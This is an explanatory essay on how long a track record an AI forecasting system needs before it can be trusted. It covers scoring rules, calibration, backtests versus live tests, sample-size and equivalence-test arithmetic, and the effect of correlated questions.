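# How long a track record an AI forecasting system needs before it earns trust

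## What a forecasting track record is and how it is scored

A forecasting track record lists the probabilities a forecaster gave for events before anyone knew the outcomes, and what then happened. Weather forecasters have kept such records for generations. AI systems now have them too, covering elections, economic figures, company news and wars. Most of these systems consist of a general language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a scaffold, which is a program that has the model search for news, prompts it through a research routine and combines its answers into one number.

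The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that by November 2026 the best AI forecasting systems equalled or beat top human forecasters on the traditional kinds of question. In the summer tournament of the forecasting website Metaculus, a team of ten professionals finished ahead of the ten best bots, but the difference was not statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

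People usually learn about an AI forecasting system from its makers. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes a start-up founder whose system, Preseen, had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. Alexander also asked FutureSearch, a rival company's system, how likely it is that respiratory infections in the United States will fall by half by 2040. FutureSearch gave a 7% chance, with 212 sources, in an answer that took five minutes and cost $8. Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human forecaster with a strong record gave 5 to 10%.

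Nobody can check those numbers before 2040. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but three forecasters who have read the same literature can all be wrong. A foundation deciding this year whether to fund work on colds must judge how much weight to give the 7% forecast, and it has little evidence except the system's record on other questions.

### From a probability to a score

Those other questions must be resolved, meaning that someone has recorded the outcome under rules fixed in advance. Metaculus's example of a typical question is whether OpenAI would file its first registration statement for a stock-market listing before March 15, 2026. Because the question specifies a date and a document, there is little room for dispute about the outcome. The question about colds is more ambiguous, which is why the human forecaster gave a range.

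Meteorologists had quarrelled for more than half a century over how to grade forecasts when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the measure that now bears that name. For a yes-or-no question, write the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. (Some authors flip the sign, and some add up the errors on both "yes" and "no", which doubles the figure. It pays to check before comparing two papers.)

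The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast of 0.7 scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not. Here higher is better, and zero is perfect.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log, event happens | Log, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
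| 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

The two scores differ in how heavily they penalize extreme forecasts that turn out wrong. A Brier score cannot exceed 1, but a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a log score of minus infinity. Metaculus avoids infinite scores by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

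The choice of score matters most for rare events. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) shows that the Brier score penalizes an error of a given size equally anywhere on the probability scale, while the log score penalizes it far more near 0 and 1. Suppose a system says 0.1% for events that really have a 1% chance. Its average Brier penalty for this error is the same as for saying 49.1% for a coin toss, but its average log penalty is more than eighty times as large as for the coin toss. Anyone who wants forecasts of wars or market crashes should prefer to see the log score, because a system can have an excellent average Brier score while understating the probability of every disaster tenfold.

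### Why honest probabilities score best

Some plausible scoring rules reward forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule in which the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to the correct outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest forecast of about 17% earns 0.72 on average under this rule, while a forecast of 5% earns 0.80.

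The Brier score closes that loophole. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right depends only on p, the event's true probability. The second is the penalty for forecasting anything other than p, and it is zero only when q equals p. If p is 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21. Saying 0.9 raises the expected score to 0.25, the same as saying 0.5, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.30. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper when stating one's real belief is the only way to get the best expected result. The log score is also strictly proper.

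This protection holds when forecasters try to maximize their average score, but not when they compete for a first-place prize. MacKay ran into this problem in a World Cup contest at the University of York's mathematics department. Leading with a few matches to go, MacKay submitted more cautious probabilities than the calculated ones to protect the lead. A runner-up has the opposite incentive, to take big risks in the hope of catching up. Knowing what the entrants stood to win therefore helps in judging whether a contest record reflects their sincere beliefs.

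### Calibration and accuracy

A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Good forecasting also requires sharpness, which for yes-or-no events means how close the probabilities are to 0% or 100%. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) distinguish the two in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. Their standard example is the climatological forecaster, who is calibrated but not sharp because they issue the long-run frequency every day, regardless of current conditions.

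In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a climatological forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at those rates, so this forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.09. A third divides the days the same way but is underconfident, saying 80% when the true rate is 90% and 20% when it is 10%. The third forecaster is badly calibrated but scores 0.10, far better than the first.

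This follows from a standard decomposition, which MacKay derives. An average Brier score equals the unavoidable uncertainty in the events (0.21 in this town), minus a term for how well the forecaster separates likely days from unlikely ones (0.12 for the second and third forecasters), plus a term for miscalibration (0.01 for the third). Miscalibration is often the easier fault to repair. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that using a simple formula to stretch or shrink the bots' probabilities afterwards improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Such a formula cannot improve a system's ability to separate wet days from dry ones.

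### What a single outcome can show

If a 70% forecast is exactly right, the event still fails to happen three times in ten, so a single failure is only weak evidence against it. The worse forecaster can even score better on a single event. If an event has an 80% chance, someone who says 99% will outscore someone who says 80% whenever it happens, which is four times in five. The person who says 99% will still have the worse average in the long run, because the penalty is so large when the event doesn't happen.

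FutureSearch puts the chance that cold infections will halve by 2040 at 7%, and Preseen puts it at 8.8%. If they have not halved by then, the outcome will favour FutureSearch by a ratio of 93 to 91.2, or about 1.02 to 1. That is very weak evidence, and telling two good forecasters apart takes many such results.

### Why the questions must be the same

The accumulated score means little until the reader knows how hard the questions were. Alexander gives the example of a system that gets every question right, where the questions ask whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The same problem arises with more realistic questions. Where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who knows only that frequency has a Brier score of 0.25. Where it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster who knows only the frequency scores 0.09. A skilled forecaster in the wetter place might score 0.15 and look worse than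 the unskilled forecaster in the drier one.

One remedy is a skill score, which expresses the improvement over a simple reference forecast as a share of the possible improvement. The 0.15 in the wet place becomes 1 − 0.15/0.25 = 0.4, and the desert forecaster gets zero. This helps, but rescaling also changes the penalty for a given error, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper even when the underlying score is. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events. For instance, Metaculus lists one AI system with a Brier score of 0.093 on 177 of its own questions and another with 0.108 on two rounds of a different benchmark, but we can't tell from these scores which system is better.

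Two forecasters can be compared by the difference in their scores on the same questions. Their forecasts must also be from the same time, since a later forecast can draw on more news. Metaculus takes both forecasts as they stood at one moment, subtracts one log score from the other and multiplies by 100. If one forecaster said 80% and the other 70%, the first gains 13 points if the event happens and loses 41 if it does not. The average over all the questions is the head-to-head score that Metaculus uses to compare bots with professionals, and a score of zero means equal accuracy.

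### Backtests, live tests and trading results

AI developers offer three quite different things under the name of a track record.

In a backtest, the system "forecasts" events whose outcomes the testers already know, while the testers try to withhold anything written after the supposed forecast date. Backtesting is fast, so a company can run hundreds of questions in a day and repeat the test for every new version of its system. But later information still gets through, in the model's training data or in its search results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes many forms of this temporal leakage and also doubts that a good backtest predicts performance in real use. Several claims of human-level forecasting have rested on backtests, which Metaculus does not regard as conclusive.

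A live test records forecasts before the outcomes exist, so a model cannot have memorised the answers, as Epoch AI notes. ForecastBench, a public benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, works this way, and so do Metaculus's tournaments. Live tests take time because forecasts cannot be scored until the outcomes are known. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, each live question also expires when it resolves. A developer who replaces the model therefore has to start a new live record.

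Trading results also come from bets made before the outcome, with money at stake, and people have good reason to be impressed by them. But profit depends on bet sizes, the choice of markets and fees as well as accuracy. In the ideal case where a trader pays no fees and always stakes the fraction of the bank that maximises its long-run growth (the Kelly rule), the logarithm of the bank's growth factor exactly equals the trader's total log score minus the market's. Turning $35 into $2 million multiplies the money about 57,000 times, so it would correspond to a total lead of about 11 log points. Over 1,100 bets, that is a lead of 0.01 a bet. Over 20 bets, the same lead could come from a few successful long shots. The founder's two dollar figures are consistent with both records, though a reader would weigh those records very differently.

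### The yardsticks

The simplest comparison is with base rates, which are how often similar events have happened before. This comparison is easy to skip, but it matters because many questions about whether something dramatic will happen by next month can be answered well by giving a low probability without any analysis.

ForecastBench has collected forecasts from members of the public and from superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in the Good Judgment Project (which grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research) and its successors. It reports accuracy on a Brier Index, where a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the superforecasters' score as 68.9 and the ordinary human average as 62.8. On these questions, even the superforecasters scored closer to 50 than to 100.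 Harford illustrates 68.9 with a forecaster who gives a 68.9% probability to each of a series of events, all of which then happen.

Metaculus also has its own elite group, the Pro Forecasters, chosen for their track records and paid to answer some of its tournament questions. In spring 2026, ten of them answered 99 of the 297 questions given to the bots. The Pro Forecasters and the superforecasters are different people answering different questions, so matching one group doesn't show that a system can match the other.

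The last benchmark is the market price. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 63 cents implies a probability of roughly 63%. The price combines what many traders know, and some of them now use AI forecasters.

### Four claims a record might support

When a company calls its forecasting system accurate, it may mean that the system beats base rates. Beating base rates is the least a buyer should ask for, and it is enough to show that the system's research adds useful information.

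Saying that an AI forecasting system has earned trust may mean that it matches skilled humans. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, by Alexander's estimate, so an $8 forecast from the system only has to be nearly as good as theirs. Testers have to define "nearly" as a number, called an equivalence margin, before they see the results. Otherwise, any small or noisy test that fails to find a difference will be mistaken for proof that the two are equal.

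Beating the market is a separate requirement that matters to traders, because matching the price earns them nothing after fees. It is nearly irrelevant to the foundation with its question about colds, since many of the questions people bring to these systems have no market.

The most useful claim for the foundation is that the system is calibrated well enough for the decision at hand, which requires no comparison with a rival. Suppose a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, so it is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss exceeds 10%. If the system forecasts 7%, the foundation would skip the precaution, and that would still be the right choice if the true chance were 5% or 9%. It would be the wrong choice if events that the system puts at 7% happen 15% of the time. An average score over the whole record can't rule out that error. Checking for it requires forecasts near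 7% on similar questions, and a record of 300 questions may contain only a couple of dozen.

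## How many questions it takes to tell skill from luck

Suppose two forecasters face a long series of events, each with an even chance of happening. One says 50% every time, which is exactly right, and the other says 60%. The first gets a Brier score of 0.25 on every question. The second gets 0.16 when the event happens, which is better by 0.09, and 0.36 when it doesn't, which is worse by 0.11. Each outcome occurs about half the time, so the second forecaster does worse by an average of 0.01 per question. Luck on any one question therefore affects the comparison about ten times as much as skill does.

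A ten-point error is serious in a forecast of an election or a war, but detecting one takes roughly 780 questions.

### Where the number comes from

Call the two forecasts q and r, the true probability p, and the outcome X (1 or 0, as before). The difference between the two Brier scores on one question is

D = (q − X)² − (r − X)² = (q − r)(q + r − 2X).

A positive D means that the forecaster who said r did better. Since X equals 1 with probability p,

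mean of D = (q − p)² − (r − p)²

variance of D = 4(q − r)²p(1 − p).

The mean is the real difference in skill. The variance measures luck, and it grows with the distance between the two forecasts. MacKay derives both expressions. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a benchmark that scores AI agents against prices on the betting exchange Polymarket, gives the same variance.

The average of D over N independent questions has a standard error of s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of D (the square root of its variance). In the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, a gap is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Two equally good forecasters will produce a gap that large one time in twenty.

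The tester also wants a good chance of detecting a difference that really exists. This chance is the test's statistical power, and 80% is a common target. To reach it, the true mean difference, Δ, has to lie 0.84 standard errors beyond the 1.96 threshold, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. So Δ must equal 2.8 standard errors, which gives

N = (2.8 × s/Δ)².

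Chalmers' *Calculation of sample sizes with normal distribution as a model* gives the general formula for any average. In the example, s is 0.10 and Δ is 0.01, so N is 28², or about 780. If the rival's forecast is 55% instead of 60%, s is 0.05 and Δ is 0.0025, so N rises to about 3,100. Halving the error quadruples the number of questions because the noise (s) falls by half while the penalty (Δ) falls by three quarters.

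The next table gives the chances for smaller and larger tests, again with even events and one exact forecaster.

| Questions | Rival 10 points off: rival leads | Rival 10 points off: test detects it | Rival 5 points off: rival leads | Rival 5 points off: test detects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24% | 11% | 36% | 5% |
| 100 | 16% | 17% | 31% | 7% |
| 400 | 2% | 52% | 16% | 17% |
| 780 | 0.3% | 80% | 8% | 29% |
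| 3,100 | about 0 | about 100% | 0.3% | 80% |

After 100 questions, the exact forecaster has an 84% chance of being ahead of the rival who is ten points off, but only a 17% chance of having a statistically significant lead.

### Two imperfect forecasters

In practice neither forecaster is exact. Suppose one is typically off by ten percentage points and the other by five, in random directions, on events with a 50% chance of happening. The gap in skill is now 0.0075, three quarters of what it was before, but the test needs about 1,740 questions, more than twice as many. The better forecaster's errors now add to the noise from the other's.

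The number of questions needed to rank two forecasters depends heavily on whether their errors are in the same direction. Suppose every event has a 50% chance of happening. If one forecaster always says 60% and the other 55%, about 350 questions are enough. If one says 60% and the other 45%, the errors are the same size, but it takes 3,100 questions. Two AI systems built on the same model may well err in the same direction, which would make them easier to rank than their similar scores suggest.

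When the two forecasts are identical, both the mean and the variance of D are zero, so the question contributes nothing to the comparison, however hard it was. If two systems differ by ten points on one question in ten and agree on the other nine, the 780 questions needed become 7,800. A developer can easily lengthen a record with questions that every competent forecaster answers alike, so a reader should ask how many questions the forecasters disagreed on.

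Two forecasters can also be told apart with far fewer questions if both answer the same ones, because most of the luck in how events turn out cancels when their scores are compared. If events happen 80% of the time, and one forecaster says 80% while the other says 90%, about 500 shared questions will separate them. If each answers a separate set of equally hard questions, each needs more than 12,000.

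Nobody knows the true probabilities of real events, but a tester can estimate s from the record by subtracting one score from the other on every question and measuring how much the differences vary. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares pairs of language models this way on a sample of 3,000 settled Polymarket questions. It estimates the margin of error on each average difference with a bootstrap, which means redrawing the questions at random many times and measuring how much the average changes.

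### Likely and unlikely events

When one forecaster is exact and the other is off by d, the formula becomes N = 7.84 × 4p(1 − p)/d². The factor 4p(1 − p) is 1 for an event with a 50% chance, 0.36 for one with a 10% chance and 0.04 for one with a 1% chance. Outcomes are more predictable when the probability is far from 50%, so there is less noise, and about 280 questions are enough to detect a ten-point error on events with a 10% chance.

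But for rare events, the errors that matter are proportional, such as forecasting 2% when the true probability is 1%, and they seldom reach ten percentage points. The table shows how many questions it takes to detect a forecaster who doubles the true probability.

| True probability | Forecast | Questions needed | Events expected among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 280 | 28 |
| 5% | 10% | 600 | 30 |
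| 1% | 2% | 3,100 | 31 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 31,000 | 31 |

The number of questions needed rises sharply as the events get rarer, while the number of events needed stays at about thirty. *Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) proves a similar result for forecasts of the range within which a price or the load on an electricity grid will stay 99% of the time. These forecasts are judged by how often the outcome falls outside the range, so a comparison of two of them over ten thousand rounds rests on little more than a hundred informative rounds.

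If a system forecasts 0.1% when the true probability is 1%, the formula gives a required sample of about 3,800 questions with the Brier score but only about 2,100 with the log score.

With fewer questions than this, the test can favour the worse forecaster as well as miss a real difference. Suppose 100 events each have a 1% chance, and one system correctly says 1% while another says 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the system that said 0.1% scores better on every question, by nearly the same amount each time. Because the differences vary so little, a standard test will then show a highly significant win for the worse forecaster. Coelho finds the same fault in the Diebold–Mariano test, the usual test for comparing two series of forecasts, after applying it to risk forecasts for seven stock indices in 250-day windows. Of the significant results that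 favoured the less cautious model, 18.4% contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those that favoured the more cautious one.

Skill is especially hard to tell from luck in earthquake forecasting because the events are rare. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) examines events with a probability of 0.001, in sets of 2,000 to 20,000 cases. It recommends checking, before looking at the outcomes, whether the expected amount of data is enough to distinguish the forecasts. Developers of AI forecasting systems could do the same check in a few minutes.

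### A rule of thumb and a simulation

MacKay's upper limit on the standard error of the average Brier difference requires only the two sets of forecasts, not the true probabilities. Because 4p(1 − p) is never more than 1, the standard error is at most δ/√N, where δ is the typical (root mean square) difference between the two forecasts. If two forecasters typically differ by 0.1, the limit after 100 questions is 0.01, and a gap of more than two standard errors, or 0.02, makes equal skill look implausible.

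That is twice the average gap between a forecaster whose probabilities are off by ten points and one whose probabilities are exactly right, so the better forecaster needs some luck to show a gap that large over 100 questions. MacKay applied the rule to the World Cup contest at York, which MacKay had won by 0.002 over 64 matches, and concluded that the win was probably luck. Skill is even harder to identify when there are more entrants. Inácio, Izbicki and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup*, simulated a contest in which one of 57 entrants had exactly the right probabilities, and that entrant won only 28% of the time.

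Bosse, a researcher at Metaculus, tested the two-forecaster case by simulation in *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*. In each of 1,000 runs, Bosse drew 1,000 true probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, and then drew an outcome for each. One forecaster knew the true probabilities. The others' forecasts were the true probabilities with random noise added to the log odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)), so that a given amount of noise moves a 50% forecast by more percentage points than a 95% one. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 1. At 1, a typical error turns a true 50% into 73% or 27%. At 0.5, it turns 50% into 62% or 38%, and the average error over all the questions is 6.5 percentage points.

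Bosse scored every forecaster with the log score and tested the paired differences for significance. With 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill was significant less than half of the time. With 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one in about 8% of runs, and a forecaster with half as much noise beat it in about 24%.

These win rates fit the formula well, although Bosse used a different score and a full range of probabilities. The 24% matches the first table's figure for a ten-point error on even events, so exposing the forecaster at level 0.5 should also take about 780 questions. By the same arithmetic, exposing the noisiest one should take about 200. A reader of Bosse's essay reached a similar answer using only the binomial distribution. If events happen 45% of the time and a forecaster always says 55%, that forecaster will look better than an exact one whenever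 more than half of the events happen. The chance of that is 24% with 51 events and 8% with 201.

### Whether small differences matter

Another comment on the essay suggested that if two forecasters are so close that 100 questions can't separate them, it may not matter which is better. Bosse replied that being consistently off by ten points does matter, and that a 100-question test has trouble detecting even that.

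Both are right about some users. Suppose a precaution would prevent a loss of $1 million, the true chance of the loss is 50%, and the forecast says 60%. If the precaution costs $550,000, the buyer will pay for it and waste $50,000 on average. If it costs less than $500,000 or more than $600,000, the buyer makes the same choice as with the correct probability, so the error makes no difference. Averaged evenly over all prices from zero to $1 million, the error costs $5,000 per decision, which is half the gap in the Brier score multiplied by the loss at stake. The error is tolerable for someone who makes one such decision a year, but not for a government department or insurer that makes thousands, or for anyone whose precaution costs between $500,000 and $600,000.

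A commenter also pointed out that the top 20 entrants in a recent Metaculus cup differed by about 0.05 in average score, and argued that the differences in Bosse's simulation were therefore small compared with those in real tournaments. This argument is weaker than it looks because scores in a short tournament vary through luck as well as skill, so the observed spread exaggerates the real differences in skill.

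Traders care about much smaller edges. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect a good AI agent to beat a busy market by only 0.01 to 0.03 in Brier score. They assume that each event has a 50% chance of happening and that forecasts differ from the market price by 15 percentage points. They also use a one-sided test, which needs fewer questions because it is a test only for an advantage. Under these assumptions, it takes about 350 questions to detect an edge of 0.02, about 1,400 for 0.01, and about 5,600 for 0.005. In their simulated contest of 350 questions, three entrants that drew on the true probabilities beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of those leads was statistically significant.

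They nevertheless recommend asking at least 140 questions before drawing any conclusions about ranking. By their own formula, a test of that size reaches 80% power only when the edge is about 0.03, the top of the range they expect.

### "No significant difference" does not mean parity

Finding no significant difference between a system and skilled humans on 100 questions does not show that the system has matched them. If each event had a 50% chance of happening, a system that always said 60% would show no significant difference from a forecaster who always said 50% in 83% of such tests. A shorter test would be even less likely to detect the difference.

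Treating a non-significant result as evidence of no difference is one of the most widespread misreadings in science, according to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026). Such a result can mean that there is no difference worth caring about, or that the test was too small or noisy to find one, and readers can't tell which from the p-value alone.

Their remedy is an equivalence test, which reverses the burden of proof. The tester first sets the equivalence margin, M. The test assumes that the difference is at least M in one direction or the other, and the data have to rule out both possibilities. To do this, the tester runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level. This is equivalent to drawing a 90% confidence interval around the observed difference and checking that all of it lies between −M and M.

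Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives the sample size for the case where the true difference is zero. For paired scores it is

N = (2.93 × s/M)².

The 2.93 is the sum of 1.645, the threshold for a one-sided 5% test, and 1.28. The 1.28 is larger than the 0.84 in the earlier formula because the estimate can now be too far off in either direction, so the 20% chance of failure is split into 10% for each.

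For two forecasters who typically differ by ten percentage points on roughly even events, s is 0.10, and showing that they are equal to within 0.01 takes about 860 questions. A margin of 0.02 takes about 215, and a margin of 0.005 takes about 3,400. If the system is really worse by 0.005, showing that it is within the 0.01 margin takes about 2,500 questions instead of 860.

With 100 questions, the 90% interval extends 0.016 on either side of the observed difference, so even an exact tie would not establish equality to within 0.01. No result could do so with fewer than 271 questions. With 400 questions, an observed gap of 0.001 would establish equality to within 0.01, while a gap of 0.004 would establish neither a difference nor equality. With 3,000 questions, an observed gap of 0.005 would be significant and would also count as equality. Both can be true because the system would be worse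 by an amount that the tester had already decided to ignore.

A buyer may only need to rule out the possibility that the $8 forecast is worse than the human team's, since a better one wouldn't be a problem. Lakens notes that a single one-sided test is enough for this. It needs about 620 questions, instead of the 860 needed to test both directions.

The number of questions needed depends heavily on the margin, and a margin of 0.01 is generous. It treats a forecaster who is ten points off on every 50-50 event as borderline equal to one who is exactly right. Tightening the margin to 0.0025, the penalty for a five-point error, raises the requirement to almost 14,000 questions if the forecasts still typically differ by ten points. Tomek and colleagues say that the choice of margin should depend on the consequences of acting on the result, and they advise researchers to state and justify it prominently.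 AI forecasting has no standing convention like that of drug regulators, who require the 90% confidence interval for a generic drug's ratio to the original to lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for a margin use the smallest difference their resources allow them to test. Here that would reward small tests, because fewer questions give a wider margin, though it may be reasonable in a psychology laboratory. A developer with 100 questions would get a margin of 0.029, which is wide enough that a forecaster who is 17 percentage points off on every question would count as equal to a perfect one.

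### Checking calibration

Checking calibration means testing a proportion, and the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, gives the sample size for that. If the stated probability is a and the true frequency is b, then at the two-sided 5% level and 80% power

N = [(1.96√(a(1 − a)) + 0.84√(b(1 − b)))/(a − b)]².

It takes about 170 forecasts to tell a stated 70% from a true 60%, and about 680 to tell it from a true 65%. Telling a stated 1% from a true 2% takes about 980 forecasts, among which about ten events would happen if the true rate were 1% and about twenty if it were 2%. The handbook's correction for small counts raises the 170 to about 180 and the 980 to about 1,080.

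These are counts of forecasts at one stated probability, but a record's forecasts are spread over the whole scale. If one forecast in ten is close to 70%, collecting 170 of them takes 1,700 questions. Pooling forecasts helps when the tester suspects general overconfidence. A 30% forecast that an event will happen is also a 70% forecast that it won't, so the tester can count the two together.

The foundation with the question about colds wanted to know whether events that the system puts at 7% happen 15% of the time. By this formula, it needs about 100 forecasts near 7%. If a 300-question record contains 24 such forecasts, getting 100 would take about 1,250 questions. Suppose two of the 24 events happened. That is 8%, close to the forecast, but the 95% interval for the true frequency would still run from about 1% to 27%, so the record would give the foundation almost no protection against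 the error it is worried about.

### When nothing has happened yet

Some of the most important forecasts are about events that never occurred during the record. For example, a system may have given a 1% chance to each of 100 possible wars, none of which broke out. Medical researchers have the same problem when a drug trial finds no cases of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* attributes to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Under this rule, if an event has not happened in n trials, and n is above 30, the upper end of the 95% interval for its probability is 3/n.

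The rule comes from finding the highest true rate, p, that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no events in n forecasts. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n. So the 100 peaceful outcomes are compatible with a true rate of 3%, three times the forecast. It takes 300 forecasts without an event to show that the rate is no higher than 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is no higher than 0.1%.

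A well-calibrated system is unlikely to produce such a clean record. If the true rate is exactly 1%, 300 cases will include three events on average, and the chance of seeing none is only 5%. A long run without events is therefore better evidence that the forecasts were too high than that they were right. To confirm a 1% forecast, a tester has to wait for some of the events to happen.

### From questions to years

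How long testing takes depends on how many questions the tester can ask and how soon they resolve. In the table, the first two schedules use questions that resolve in six weeks, and the third uses questions that resolve in five years. The calibration rows assume that one forecast in ten falls near the probability being tested.

| Purpose of the test | Questions | 100 a quarter, six weeks each | 1,000 a quarter, six weeks each | 100 a year, five years each |
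|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expose a ten-point error | 780 | 2 years | 4 months | 13 years |
| Show equality to within 0.01 | 860 | 2¼ years | 4 months | 14 years |
| Tell a stated 70% from a true 60% | 1,700 | 4½ years | 6½ months | 22 years |
| Expose a five-point error | 3,100 | 8 years | 11 months | 36 years |
| Tell a stated 1% from a true 2% | 9,800 | 25 years | 2½ years | 103 years |

Human question writers would struggle to keep up the middle schedule, but AI can now do much of the work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at FutureSearch that uses language models to write questions and later determine the outcomes. The system produced 1,499 questions, almost twice the number needed to detect a ten-point error. Comparisons with human forecasters are harder to scale up because each question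 takes time from several skilled people.

Spreading the 3,100 questions over a year takes longer than asking them all on the same day, but it gives a better test. If a tester asked them all at once, the outcomes would be known in six weeks, but they would all depend on the same six weeks of news. Correlated questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

Asking more questions doesn't make long-range forecasts resolve sooner. If a tester asked 780 five-year questions tomorrow, the first result still wouldn't arrive until the end of 2031. If the tester asked 100 a year instead, the test wouldn't have enough outcomes to detect a ten-point error until late 2039.

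## Correlated and wrongly resolved questions

In 2024 Metaculus asked whether each of 15 countries would confirm infections with clade I mpox before January 1, 2025. If the virus spread, many of the answers would be yes, and if it stayed contained, most would be no. A forecaster who guessed right about the outbreak would get up to 15 good scores from that one guess.

The sample sizes worked out so far assume that luck on one question has nothing to do with luck on the next. When questions are correlated, luck averages out more slowly. The effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would carry as much information as the correlated ones actually asked. If n questions fall into groups of m, and the scores within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is

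n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The denominator is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, credits to the survey statistician Leslie Kish.

Suppose a record has 500 questions about 50 news stories, ten to a story, and the correlation within a story, ρ, is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 500 questions give about as much information as 135 independent ones. A test would detect the ten-point error from the previous section 61% of the time with 500 independent questions, but only 21% of the time with these. If the tester ignores the correlation, the real standard error is 1.9 times the calculated one, and tests of two equally good forecasters will show a "significant" difference 31% of the time instead of 5%.

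A correlation of 0.3 is plausible. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models on a test that poses the same maths problems in ten languages. Allowing for the grouping of each problem's versions made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. Forecasts can be less correlated. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026), models forecast the same prediction markets at successive dates, and the correlations were 0.008 for one model and 0.141 for another. In groups of ten, 500 questions would be equivalent to 466 independent questions at the first correlation and 220 at the second.

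When two forecasters are compared, what counts is the correlation between their score differences. For two questions i and j, with forecasts q and r and outcomes X as before, the covariance of the Brier differences is

4(qᵢ − rᵢ)(qⱼ − rⱼ) × Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ).

If a bot gives higher probabilities than the professionals for all 15 mpox countries, the outbreak pushes all 15 comparisons in favor of the same forecaster. If the bot's probabilities are higher for about half the countries and lower for the others, most of the shared luck cancels. The same set of questions can therefore provide more evidence about one pair of forecasters than about another.

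Even a weak correlation can greatly reduce a record's effective sample size if it affects every question. Paleka and colleagues imagine a hidden fair coin that decides whether every toss in a series has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. To a forecaster who can't see the hidden coin, each toss has a 50% chance of heads, and the correlation between any two tosses is only 1/9. Yet the effective sample size is less than nine for 500 tosses and still less than nine for 5,000, because it can't exceed 1/ρ when every pair has correlation ρ. A forecaster who always says two thirds will beat one who always says 50% about half the time, however long the series. Their real example of a hidden coin is the 2024 US presidential election, which affected the answers to questions a system might have been asked that September about American policy in 2025.

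### Question weights

Metaculus proposed to count related questions at less than full weight, both in the scores and in the tests of significance. A hundred identical questions would get a weight of 1/100 each and count as one. For N logically related questions, such as whether a figure will exceed 0, 1 or 2, each gets a weight of

log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1).

The rough reasoning is that N thresholds divide the possible values into N + 1 ranges, and it takes log₂(N + 1) yes-or-no answers to pick out one of them. The last column of the table gives the correlation at which the design-effect formula would produce the same total.

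| Related questions | Weight of each | Total weight | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 0.21 |
| 64 | 0.09 | 5.9 | 0.16 |

The formula treats two related questions as near-duplicates and a large group of them as loosely connected, whatever their subject. That is often reasonable, but the formula doesn't account for how correlated the outcomes actually are.

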